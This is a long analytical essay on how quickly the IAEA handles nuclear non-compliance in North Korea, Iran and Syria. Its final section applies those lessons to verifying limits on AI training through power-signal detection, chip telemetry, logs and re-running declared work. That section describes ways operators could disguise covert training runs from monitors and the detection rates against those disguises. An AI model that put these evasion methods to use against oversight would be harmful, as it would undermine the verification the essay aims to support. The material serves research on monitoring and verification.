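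Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The Board had again postponed its report to the Security Council, this time citing its support for talks between Washington and Tehran. It did not order the report until 9 September 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites by 19 November.

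### Why North Korea's case moved faster

| | North Korea | Iran, 2002–2006 | Iran, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anomaly | July 1992 | August 2002 | 2019 |
| First Board resolution | 25 February 1993 | 12 September 2003 | 19 June 2020 |
| Non-compliance finding | 1 April 1993 | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Finding delay | about 9 months | 3 years 1 month | about 6 years |
| Further wait for report to Security Council | days | over 4 months | 15 months |

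The quality of the physical evidence explains part of the difference. In North Korea, inspectors measured material that the state had handed over, and the results contradicted its declaration within about three months. The particles that inspectors found in Iran from 2019 onward were traces of work that had ended many years earlier. But evidence can't explain most of the delay in the first Iranian case, because the Agency had documented Iran's breaches in detail by November 2003, whereas it never established how much plutonium was missing in North Korea.

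Partial cooperation probably mattered more. North Korea's flat refusal gave the Board a simple breach to vote on. Iran kept answering some questions and admitting inspectors to some places, so the Board usually had another meeting or a promised document to wait for. A state that wants to delay a finding therefore does better to cooperate a little than to refuse outright. But a state that is honestly sorting out old records may behave in much the same way.

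In both Iranian cases, the Board had a further reason to wait, because many members thought a finding might wreck negotiations that could achieve more than the Agency could. In the North Korean case, the Board had no comparable talks to protect in early 1993, and North Korea's announcement that it was leaving the NPT removed much of the reason for restraint.

The voting rules were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference by themselves, but the Board's custom of seeking consensus may help to. In February and March 1993 it passed its first two resolutions on North Korea without a vote. The Independent reported that China and Libya voted against the final one on 1 April. The 2005 finding on Iran passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. ElBaradei regretted the split but said the decision was still valid. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005)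 cited the split as proof that there was no international consensus. If the Board wants to deny an accused state this argument, it has to spend time persuading doubtful members.

### Patience and its rewards

Iran's conduct between late 2003 and August 2005 is the best argument for patience. Inspectors had wider access than before, Iran corrected many of its breaches, and it did not enrich uranium for part of that time. An early finding might have ended this cooperation. North Korea, which faced the fastest process, announced its withdrawal from the NPT within weeks of the formal request for inspections.

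Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* examines how the Agency handled these and other cases. One was Syria, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor long before the Board made a finding. None of the cases followed the process set out in the Statute. Findlay concluded that skilful diplomacy works better than a rigid formula.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the Agency must deal with non-compliance promptly. It argues that Iran exploited the Agency's inconsistent reporting on different countries, since Iran could compare its own treatment with that of Libya, South Korea and Egypt. When the Board makes an exception for good diplomatic reasons, the next accused state can cite it as a precedent.

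Another argument against waiting is that the Board has a duty to report non-compliance. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that the Statute makes reporting mandatory. Britain, France, Germany and the United States made the same point in a September 2026 joint statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They listed each meeting since June 2025 at which the Board had held back, and said its patience had brought no improvement.

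That account leaves out an agreement Iran and the Agency reached after the bombing on a process for resuming safeguards at the damaged sites. Iran cancelled the agreement in November 2025, after the Board passed another critical resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). One of the statement's four sponsors had also bombed the sites, so the events after June 2025 are a poor test of patience.

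The years before the bombing are a better test, and they support the critics' view. While the Agency waited for answers about old uranium, Iran built up a new stockpile of 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The delay was not the only cause, since Iran expanded its enrichment after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, but the time left to respond was shrinking while the Board waited.

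The two periods suggest judging a delay by whether the suspected activity has stopped in the meantime. From November 2004 to August 2005, Iran suspended its enrichment work and inspectors could confirm it, so delay did relatively little harm. From 2019 to 2025, enrichment continued and the Agency's questions went unanswered, and each further month made a later response harder.

### What an international finding adds

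Ifft argues that after the failure to find weapons in Iraq, most of the world will believe a respected international body before any single country. Many governments, such as Bolivia's in a technical dispute about Iran, also have no real way to judge the matter for themselves. They rely on the Agency's staff to assess the evidence, and their votes help decide whether the Board can act.

An international body can also use national intelligence without asking everyone to trust it. In North Korea, American satellite images showed the Agency where to look, but the case began with the Agency's own samples. North Korea objected to the images, but the mismatch revealed by the samples did not depend on them. In its dispute with Russia over the 9M729 missile, the United States had no international body that could gather its own evidence.

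Governments may have kept relevant intelligence from the body, so Ifft thinks it can more safely declare a state non-compliant than certify that one is compliant. Even a well-supported finding doesn't guarantee a response. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, by Koch and colleagues, compares four historical cases, and only one, the purely bilateral dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, ended in peaceful compliance. Koch and colleagues doubt that America's allies would have insisted on the radar's removal for six years if those allies had been parties to the treaty. Four cases chosen because someone cheated can't establish a general rule, but the votes on Iran clearly show how hard it is to keep many governments united.

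Whether legitimacy is worth the delay depends on who has to carry out the response. Sanctions work poorly unless many countries apply them, so in 2005 it made sense to spend time gaining support. Russia and China abstained that September, but neither vetoed the sanctions that followed. The 15 months of waiting after June 2025 achieved much less. The Board's majority grew from 19 votes to 23, but Russia and China voted against the report and, with Iran, denied that it had any legal basis. Because Russia and China can each veto Security Council action, the Arms Control Association thought new measures unlikely. UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 through a process that did not depend on the Board.

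Even North Korea's case took about nine months from the first mismatch to the finding, which is longer than a covert training run might last. Most of that time went on questions, visits and informal requests. The Board made its finding less than two months after Blix formally asked for access to two named sites.

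## Acting before a formal finding: Syria's al-Kibar reactor

A government that expects a finding to come too late may act without one. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in the eastern Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor, that Israel and the United States believed was a secret nuclear reactor. Syria belonged to the NPT and had declared no such reactor. The IAEA's Board did not find Syria in non-compliance until June 2011, and the Agency could not confirm what the building was until September 2026.

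### How the suspicion became near certainty

American officials explained their evidence to reporters on 24 April 2008 (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). In 2001, US intelligence agencies obtained information about contacts between senior Syrians and North Koreans who worked on nuclear projects. After reviewing older material, they concluded that the contacts had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were building, or where.

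New indications in 2005 pointed to Deir ez-Zor, where analysts searching satellite images found a large, unexplained building near the Euphrates. Construction had probably started in 2001, but every good image they had showed the outside already complete. Syria had added thin outer walls and a light roof, which hid a shape much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

In spring 2007, the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building at various stages of construction. The briefers would not name the source, but Israeli intelligence had obtained and shared them. The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, as in a gas-cooled graphite reactor. Only North Korea had built that type in the previous 35 years.

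Analysts still had to confirm that the photographs showed this building. They followed a ventilation duct from the reactor hall to a window in the photographs, then found the same duct and window in a satellite image. This was a better test than those passed by Curveball's claims about Iraq's supposed mobile weapons plants, because it connected the incriminating equipment itself to a known place. The analysts also considered innocent uses, but the site had no power lines to carry electricity from a power plant and no pipes for irrigation, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

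### What "low confidence" meant

The agencies gave President Bush four conclusions, with different levels of confidence at the time of the strike:

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was meant for a weapons programme | Low |

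The officials told Bush that they believed the last conclusion, because they could think of no other reason for such an expensive and risky project. But they gave it low confidence because they had found no work on a weapon and no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, without which the reactor made no sense. They said they had learned from "previous experience" to separate evidence from assessment, presumably referring to Iraq.

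This described the evidence honestly, but it did not give Bush the probability he needed to decide whether to act. A confidence level shows how much evidence supports a judgment, not how probable the judgment is. On the day of the briefing, the White House's public *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, and did not mention low confidence in that passage.

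Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir that he refused because he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons programme. After the errors over Iraq, they would not say so. The administration preferred to use diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, to get the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled. Olmert thought the danger too great for that approach. According to the briefing, Israel neither asked for a "green light" nor received one.

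### A threshold for acting

A simple rule shows how two governments with the same evidence could reach different decisions. Let p be the probability of a violation, C_f the cost of acting wrongly (when there is no violation), and C_m the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_m. Acting is better when

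p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

O'Neill applied the same rule to accusations, but here it is solved for the probability. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a mistaken action, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. At that threshold, a government should act even though it will be wrong up to nine times in ten.

The threshold depends on the response. In the table below, a miss always costs 90 units, and the other costs are illustrative.

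| Response | Cost if there is no violation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Take more satellite pictures | 1 | 1% |
| Ask the IAEA to inspect | 10 | 10% |
| Accuse Syria publicly | 60 | 40% |
| Bomb the building | 360 | 80% |

These thresholds assume that each response would remove the danger. If a request for inspection had only a one-in-three chance of doing so, the loss from not making it would fall by two-thirds, to 30 units, and the threshold would rise to 25 percent.

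The relevant probability also differs between responses. An undeclared reactor would break Syria's obligations whatever its purpose, so the case for an inspection or an accusation depended only on whether the building was a reactor, which was nearly certain by late spring 2007. The case for bombing also depended on whether Syria wanted plutonium for weapons. Suppose officials put the chance of a reactor at 95 percent, and the chance that such a reactor was for weapons at 80 percent. The combined probability is 76 percent, just short of the 80 percent needed to justify bombing if a mistaken strike would be four times as bad as failing to strike a weapons reactor. If it would be only three times as bad, the threshold falls to 75 percent and the strike is justified.

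Bush and Olmert could have agreed on all the evidence and still disagreed about bombing. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more directly than the United States. The United States had also recently invaded Iraq because of weapons that did not exist, and a second such mistake would have done the country serious harm.

Under the rule, even a 25 percent suspicion, which analysts might reasonably have had in 2006, would have met the threshold for requesting an inspection if the request had a one-in-three chance of working. Nobody made a request, probably because it would have revealed to Syria that others had found the site and might have exposed the source of the photographs. The calculation should include those losses, which could raise the threshold considerably.

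### The start-up deadline

Syria finished the reactor's cooling pipeline and pump house in early August 2007, and American analysts could see nothing left to build. They thought the reactor could start at any time, though weeks or months of testing first were more likely. Bombing a reactor that has run for a while can spread radioactive material, and this one stood close to a major river. A strike after it had been running would therefore do far more harm, even if the suspicion was correct.

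The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait and learn more. If the reactor was equally likely to start up in each of the next 20 weeks, each week of waiting would add five percentage points to the chance that it was already running. Waiting would make sense only if the government was likely enough to learn something in that time that would change its decision. The main uncertainty was whether Syria had a weapons programme, and more time would probably not have resolved it. In April 2008, after another seven months of searching, the agencies still had low confidence on that question.

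Diplomacy was a better reason to wait, because some responses could still have worked after start-up. Syria would still have had to run the reactor for perhaps a year, remove the fuel and separate the plutonium in a plant that nobody had found. So the response window was probably weeks for a fairly safe air strike and more than a year for inspections and sanctions. But Washington's plan relied on a threat of force, which would have become much less believable after start-up.

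### From the strike to the Board's finding

Syria began destroying the ruins within weeks, often at night or under tarpaulins. It blew up what remained of the building on 10 October and had covered the site with earth by the end of the month. President Assad told the BBC that the target had been an unfinished, empty building "related to the military". Al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) points out that he could have supported that story by letting journalists visit, but did not.

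The United States briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn but told the public nothing until April 2008. Officials said they had feared that publicity would pressure Syria to retaliate and start a wider war. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018.

Director General ElBaradei complained that the Agency should have had the information earlier. VOA also quoted him as saying that Syria was obliged to report even the planning of a nuclear facility. Inspectors visited the site in June 2008, and Syria then stopped cooperating in any substantive way. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, the inspectors found a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli bombs, which was a poor explanation because uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has a different mix of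 isotopes.

Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei, did not demand a special inspection. He tried instead to corroborate the American images with publicly available evidence, as the Carnegie Endowment described in June 2011. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (24 May 2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Amano said that Syria had received "ample time" to cooperate, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. On 9 June, with Russia and China voting against, the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

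### How the strike affected the evidence

The finding came three years and nine months after the strike. Schulte (2010), in *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor*, blamed the stalemate on Syria, which had buried the reactor's remains. Although Schulte had recently been the American ambassador to the Agency, the charge is largely fair. The bombs left the heaviest concrete structures standing, and Syria removed them. In September 2026 Director General Grossi said it was "very possible" that Syria had also set off explosions to hinder investigators, according to Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*.

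Still, the strike made the cover-up easier because it gave Syria an ordinary reason to clear the site. Demolishing an intact building just before an inspection would have made the government look guilty. The bombing also gave Syria its alternative explanation for the uranium, which investigators then had to consider.

American and Israeli secrecy further hampered the investigation. Five weeks passed between the strike and the final demolition. If either government had given the photographs to the Agency on the day of the raid, inspectors could have demanded access while parts of the reactor were still above ground. Syria might have refused, but a prompt refusal would have given the Board a simple breach to vote on, as it had with North Korea. The Agency received the information more than seven months after the strike, when the best evidence was gone.

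American analysts lost much less evidence than the inspectors did. As the Syrians blew up the outer building, satellite images showed the concrete vessel and the shielded rooms around it, which matched the computer model analysts had built from the photographs. This made the Americans more confident. But inspectors were losing the evidence they could check for themselves, so the Agency had to rely more on pictures from Washington at a time when many governments distrusted American claims about secret weapons programmes.

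The strike also made a finding much less urgent. Once the reactor was destroyed, a finding could no longer help stop it, and Board members had less reason to accept a confrontation with Syria. The Agency might well have taken years anyway, as it did with Iran, so nobody can say how much of the delay the strike caused.

### What the excavation found

Assad fell in December 2024. In June 2025 the new government promised inspectors unrestricted access (Kroepke, 2025, *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*). That September the Agency disclosed that samples taken in 2024 at one of three locations connected with the reactor contained processed natural uranium. The new authorities had no information that could explain the uranium's presence, according to The Jerusalem Post.

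On 17 July 2026, Syria told the Agency about a hidden store of nuclear material. Israel and the United States had been watching a storage site known as "Site 99" for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Yet shortly before the inspectors' visit in August, American officials still described the material as yellowcake, a refined ore, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). The material turned out to be uranium metal. Grossi said inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

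The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods made in Syria (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had made roughly one full load for a reactor of that size. In 2008, reporters asked where the fuel would come from, and the briefers had no answer they could share. The discovery makes an early start-up more plausible, though the published accounts do not show whether all the rods were ready by September 2007.

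Excavators at al-Kibar also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The new evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the reactor was meant for weapons. The Agency linked one other location to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning the separation of plutonium, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). American confidence in a weapons purpose had been low because evidence of this step was missing. But the plans don't show that Syria built a reprocessing plant, and inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited in August, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026). Grossi called the reactor very efficient at making material for weapons but said that intentions "cannot be judged".

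On 9 September 2026 the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Britain supported the decision but still wanted to know where the uranium came from, its representative said (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). In *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, Pescali (2026) objects that the Agency closed the legal case without explaining North Korea's role. Grossi said he had no instructions to investigate that further.

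### Justified or unlawful

The legal case against the strike is strong. The UN Charter lets a state use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack, and the state must report its action to the Council immediately. Syria had not attacked Israel, and Israel did not report the strike to the Council. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but Syria had neither a bomb nor the plutonium to make one. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in similar circumstances.

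Few governments protested in 2007, but their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the strike, as its defenders sometimes claim, because Israel had not said what it had bombed or why. Iran (2026) told the Board on 9 September that the attacks on Syria were acts of aggression for which someone should be held accountable. Iran has an obvious interest in this legal argument because Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but that does not make the argument wrong.

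Supporters reply that the law on imminent attack does not suit nuclear programmes. By the time an attack is imminent, the bomb exists and a strike may be impossible. They would allow force at the last good opportunity to prevent the danger, which at al-Kibar was just before start-up. But each state would decide for itself when that opportunity had come, often on secret evidence. People who believed the October estimate might have considered an American strike on Iraq in 2003 lawful by this standard.

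The factual case for the strike has become much stronger. Israel was right about the reactor, it struck before anyone had loaded fuel, and no war followed. Supporters add that the Islamic State captured the area in 2014 and might have seized a working reactor. That is a reason to be glad of the result, but it is not a good argument for the decision because nobody could have predicted it in 2007.

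They also cite Syria's long obstruction as proof that diplomacy would have failed. But that obstruction came after the strike, when confessing would have brought penalties and no reward. Before the strike, Syria still had a reactor to bargain with, and it would have faced the photographs and a credible threat to bomb the site.

Neither Israel nor the United States took the case to the Agency in the about five months between getting the photographs and the strike. In 1993 the Board had found North Korea in non-compliance 51 days after a formal request for access. At that pace, a request in May 2007 could have produced a finding before Syria finished the cooling system in August. But it would also have given Syria time to strengthen its air defences, move civilians to the site or load the fuel early. Those risks were probably decisive for Olmert, who thought a Syrian reactor threatened Israel's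 existence. Still, an outside judge would find it much harder to call the strike a last resort because nobody tried the Agency first.

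## Resolving ambiguous evidence of AI training

Photographs of the equipment inside the building at al-Kibar showed analysts that it was a reactor. Photographs of a data centre would reveal much less about its use. The same chips can be used for *training* (creating or improving an AI model) one month and *inference* (running a finished model for users) the next, with no visible change to the building. An agreement limiting training would have to restrict what the chips compute, which satellites cannot photograph.

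No agreement on monitoring AI training is in force, so no government has had to resolve an alarm under one. The available evidence comes from laboratory measurements, simulations and a dispute over export controls that involves many of the same questions.

### Suspicious signs and their innocent explanations

| Observation | How a covert run could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Power use that rises and falls about once a second | Thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step | Permitted small-scale training, or other work with a regular rhythm |
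| Chips missing from an inventory | Someone has moved them to a hidden site | Breakage, repairs, resale or poor records |
| A new building with a large power supply and cooling plant | It is a secret data centre | It is a commercial data centre or a factory |
| AI researchers who change jobs together or stop publishing | A secret project has hired them | They have joined a start-up or a lawful military project |
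| An informant's report | The informant saw the run | The informant misunderstood permitted work, or wants a reward |

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that financial intelligence could also reveal chip rentals and hiring. But Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only its data centres and chips have much of a physical footprint.

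Several of these signs can have the same innocent cause. A lawful but secret military computing centre would need a new building, might take chips out of commercial inventories, and would hire researchers who then stopped publishing. Analysts should therefore not count those as three independent signs.

### Four questions behind one alarm

Before an alarm can support a finding, investigators have to answer four questions:

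- **Is it training?** Inference, scientific computing and faulty equipment can all produce similar signals.
- **Is it above the limit?** The limit would probably be a total number of arithmetic operations, added up over months and perhaps over several sites.
- **Who is responsible?** The chips' owner, the company renting them and the state where they stand may all be different.
- **Does the agreement forbid it?** The run may have begun before the agreement took effect, or an exemption may cover it.

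Strong evidence on one question may not help answer the others. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that a site is training a model. If it is, they think there is an 80 percent chance that the run is above the limit. If that is also true, they are 90 percent sure that they have identified the right culprit, and if they have, 85 percent sure that no exemption applies. The chance that all four are true is only 58 percent.

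The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of Chinese models. Six models released since April contained numerical patterns that matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched an older generation. The patterns come from the models' starting values, so they show which chips created those values. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips.

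Determining who is responsible can involve more than one country. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). American officials feared that a gap in the export rules had let Chinese firms obtain the chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). If they were right, proof that a company had the chips would not by itself have proved that it broke the rules.

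### A simulated meter for a whole data centre

When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. They use more power while computing than while exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. A meter on the site's power supply might detect this rhythm without the operator's help.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether training can be detected from a datacentre's power use. Real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks clog, which changes the frequency of its power signal, so they used a sonar technique that tracks a drifting frequency. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected it in at least 96 percent of five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1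 percent of lawful ones. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

To judge a longer period, the test combines the windows into a running score, which starts at 1. For each window it calculates p, roughly the share of lawful windows with a rhythm at least as strong. It then updates the score:

new score = old score × 1 / (2√p)

An ordinary lawful window has a p-value of about 0.5 and cuts the score by about 30 percent. A window with a stronger rhythm than all 5,000 lawful windows used for comparison multiplies the score by about 35. The test raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000, which takes only two such windows in a row, so an undisguised training run could be flagged in ten minutes.

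The researchers then tried eight kinds of disguise. Most barely affected the method, but making the rhythm very irregular, in its strongest form, hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. The test still flagged 87 percent of 200 runs disguised this way over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per lawful run. It caught 44 percent in the first hour and 75 percent within six. Nearly all of the runs that went undetected all day would have escaped however long the test continued. A less effective disguise never lasted more than six hours.

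In a trial with a very small model, the strongest disguise also required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result as undisguised training. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a leading model. If it were, an operator who disguised a three-month run would need almost twice as many chips or almost six months, and either would give the other parties more chances to notice.

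The study's main weakness is that its data did not come from a real data centre. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The false-alarm rate therefore applies to a real site only if that site's lawful work resembles the simulation. Equipment that smooths a site's power use could also flatten the signal. An operator might install it simply to protect the electricity grid, and the verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

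### A recording from one real chip

Measurements on real hardware exist only for single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their software, which learned from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen.

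Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and gave the software no examples of training. It learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged anything else. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours while it sat idle, ran inference or trained a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

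The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The recording included less than half an hour of declared inference. There were no false alarms in that time, but it was too short to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour, which is about 150 a day for one busy chip in a large data centre with many thousands of them.

The method depends on good reference recordings of lawful work. In a side test, a monitor using references recorded on a single day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work from other days. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so they will notice the omission. It is worse if the operator contaminates the reference with training, because the monitor may then accept hidden training while appearing to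 work normally. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with training they know about.

Even a perfect monitor of this type would show only that a chip's work does not match the declaration, which is less than investigators want to know. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry. The three-second delay is therefore only the time to the first signal, when the finding delay begins.

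### False alarms across 500 sites

Suppose an agreement covers 500 data centres and a verifier tests each one afresh every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent:

500 sites × 365 days × 0.001 ≈ 183 false alarms a year

That is about one every two days. If one site a year began a disguised run, and the test had an 87 percent chance of catching it, fewer than one in 200 flagged sites would have begun such a run. Seismologists faced the same base-rate problem with earthquakes.

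The figure of 183 assumes that the test restarts each day. In the simulated study, the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate covers a test of any length, so 500 tests that never restarted would be expected to produce at most 0.5 false alarms in total, however long they ran. But the score keeps shrinking while a site does lawful work. By the formula above, an undisguised run that began after a month of lawful work would take more than a day and a half to trigger the alarm, instead of ten minutes, and a disguised run could take far longer. Daily restarts produce more false alarms, but they limit how far the score can shrink, so the test can detect a new run sooner.

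Repeating the measurement removes most random errors. If a site has a 0.1 percent chance of a random alarm each day, the chance of random alarms there on two given days in a row is one in a million. A verifier who waited one more day for a second alarm would expect only one random false alarm from the 500 sites every five or six years.

Repeating a measurement does not help when a lawful workload resembles training, because the resemblance persists. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several such workloads, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, and an oscillation in the chips' own power controls. Even a more elaborate detector classified each of them as training in at least 97 percent of five-minute recordings. Lawful bulk inference, such as running a model over a huge set of documents, might also look like training, but they did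 not test it.

If five of the 500 sites did such work all year, they would set off alarms almost every day. Nearly all the alarms that passed the two-day rule would then be false. Further readings would confirm the already clear rhythm in power use but would not help the verifier determine its cause. American estimates of Soviet nuclear yields had the same flaw.

A verifier could keep a list of activities at each site that are known to resemble training, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with interference from their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could try to make training resemble something on it. The verifier needs another kind of evidence to resolve an alarm that persists.

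### Measuring how much a site has computed

Every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use might seem to show how much it has computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found on Nvidia A100 chips that it is a poor guide. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the precision of the numbers. Even when the verifier knows the precision of the declared work, an operation may use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. This uncertainty leaves room for hidden work:

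hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, a power meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because less precise arithmetic runs faster. It is an upper bound that real operators may not be able to reach. But the researchers produced pairs of runs that used the same energy, one of which included extra work equal to as much as 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

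An American order that is no longer in force required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As a rough example, suppose an agreement sets a stricter limit of 10²⁵, and a site has 10,000 A100s. Over 90 days, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the single-chip results held for the whole site, which nobody has shown, the meter could miss up to 2.8 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, almost three times the limit.

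A verifier can lower the bound to 0.059 of capacity, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in this example, which is well below the limit. This requires re-running the declared work and knowing the clock speed at which the chips ran it. The verifier must also assume that any hidden work is ordinary AI computation and that the chips never cool down. Re-running the work without knowing the clock speed barely improves the bound, leaving it at about 1. No reliable way to observe the clock speed from outside is ready for use.

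### What would settle an alarm

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then concentrate its ordinary methods on the suspected site, and only then seek more intrusive access. Each of the main methods addresses a different part of the problem and exposes different secrets.

| Method | Most useful for showing | Main gap | Secrets at risk |
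|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | What the chips were doing | The operator may have altered them | Timing and pace of experiments |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared work was real | Work that nobody declared | Code, data and the model itself |
| Chip counts | The most that a site could compute | What the chips were used for | Size and location of computing power, including military |
| Interviews | Who ordered the work, and why | Staff may lie or be afraid to talk | Plans, staff names and unrelated projects |
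| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, cables and power equipment | Work already erased | Site layout and anything else in view |

Logs are the natural place to start, because an honest operator could probably use them to match an alarm to a declared job within hours. Chips already count their own activity, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these counts to identify training with about 98 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguised cases. The larger problem is that the operator controls the chips and may be able to falsify the counts. Baker and colleagues suggest intercepting the data passing between chips with devices vetted by both sides, but these devices still need a good deal of development.

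**Re-running declared work** means choosing pieces of a job at random, repeating them in a data centre that both sides trust, and comparing the results. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole job. If 5 percent of the pieces were false, a random check of 60 pieces would find at least one false piece 95 percent of the time.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could clear a site of suspicion. The operator would show that verified jobs used so much of the chips' time that too little was left for a violation. In the example above, if verified jobs filled 95 percent of the time, the remaining 5 percent would allow only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at the same speed, roughly an eighth of the limit. The argument fails if the operator overstates how long the jobs took, so the verifier must also check their duration.

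This method works only if someone has kept the data. But training data and users' prompts may include medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies promise customers not to retain any data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data securely for perhaps a few days when nothing looks wrong. Storage costs only around 0.01 percent as much as processing the same data with a large model. But an inquiry can easily last longer than a few days, so the operator would have to stop deleting relevant data at the first alarm.

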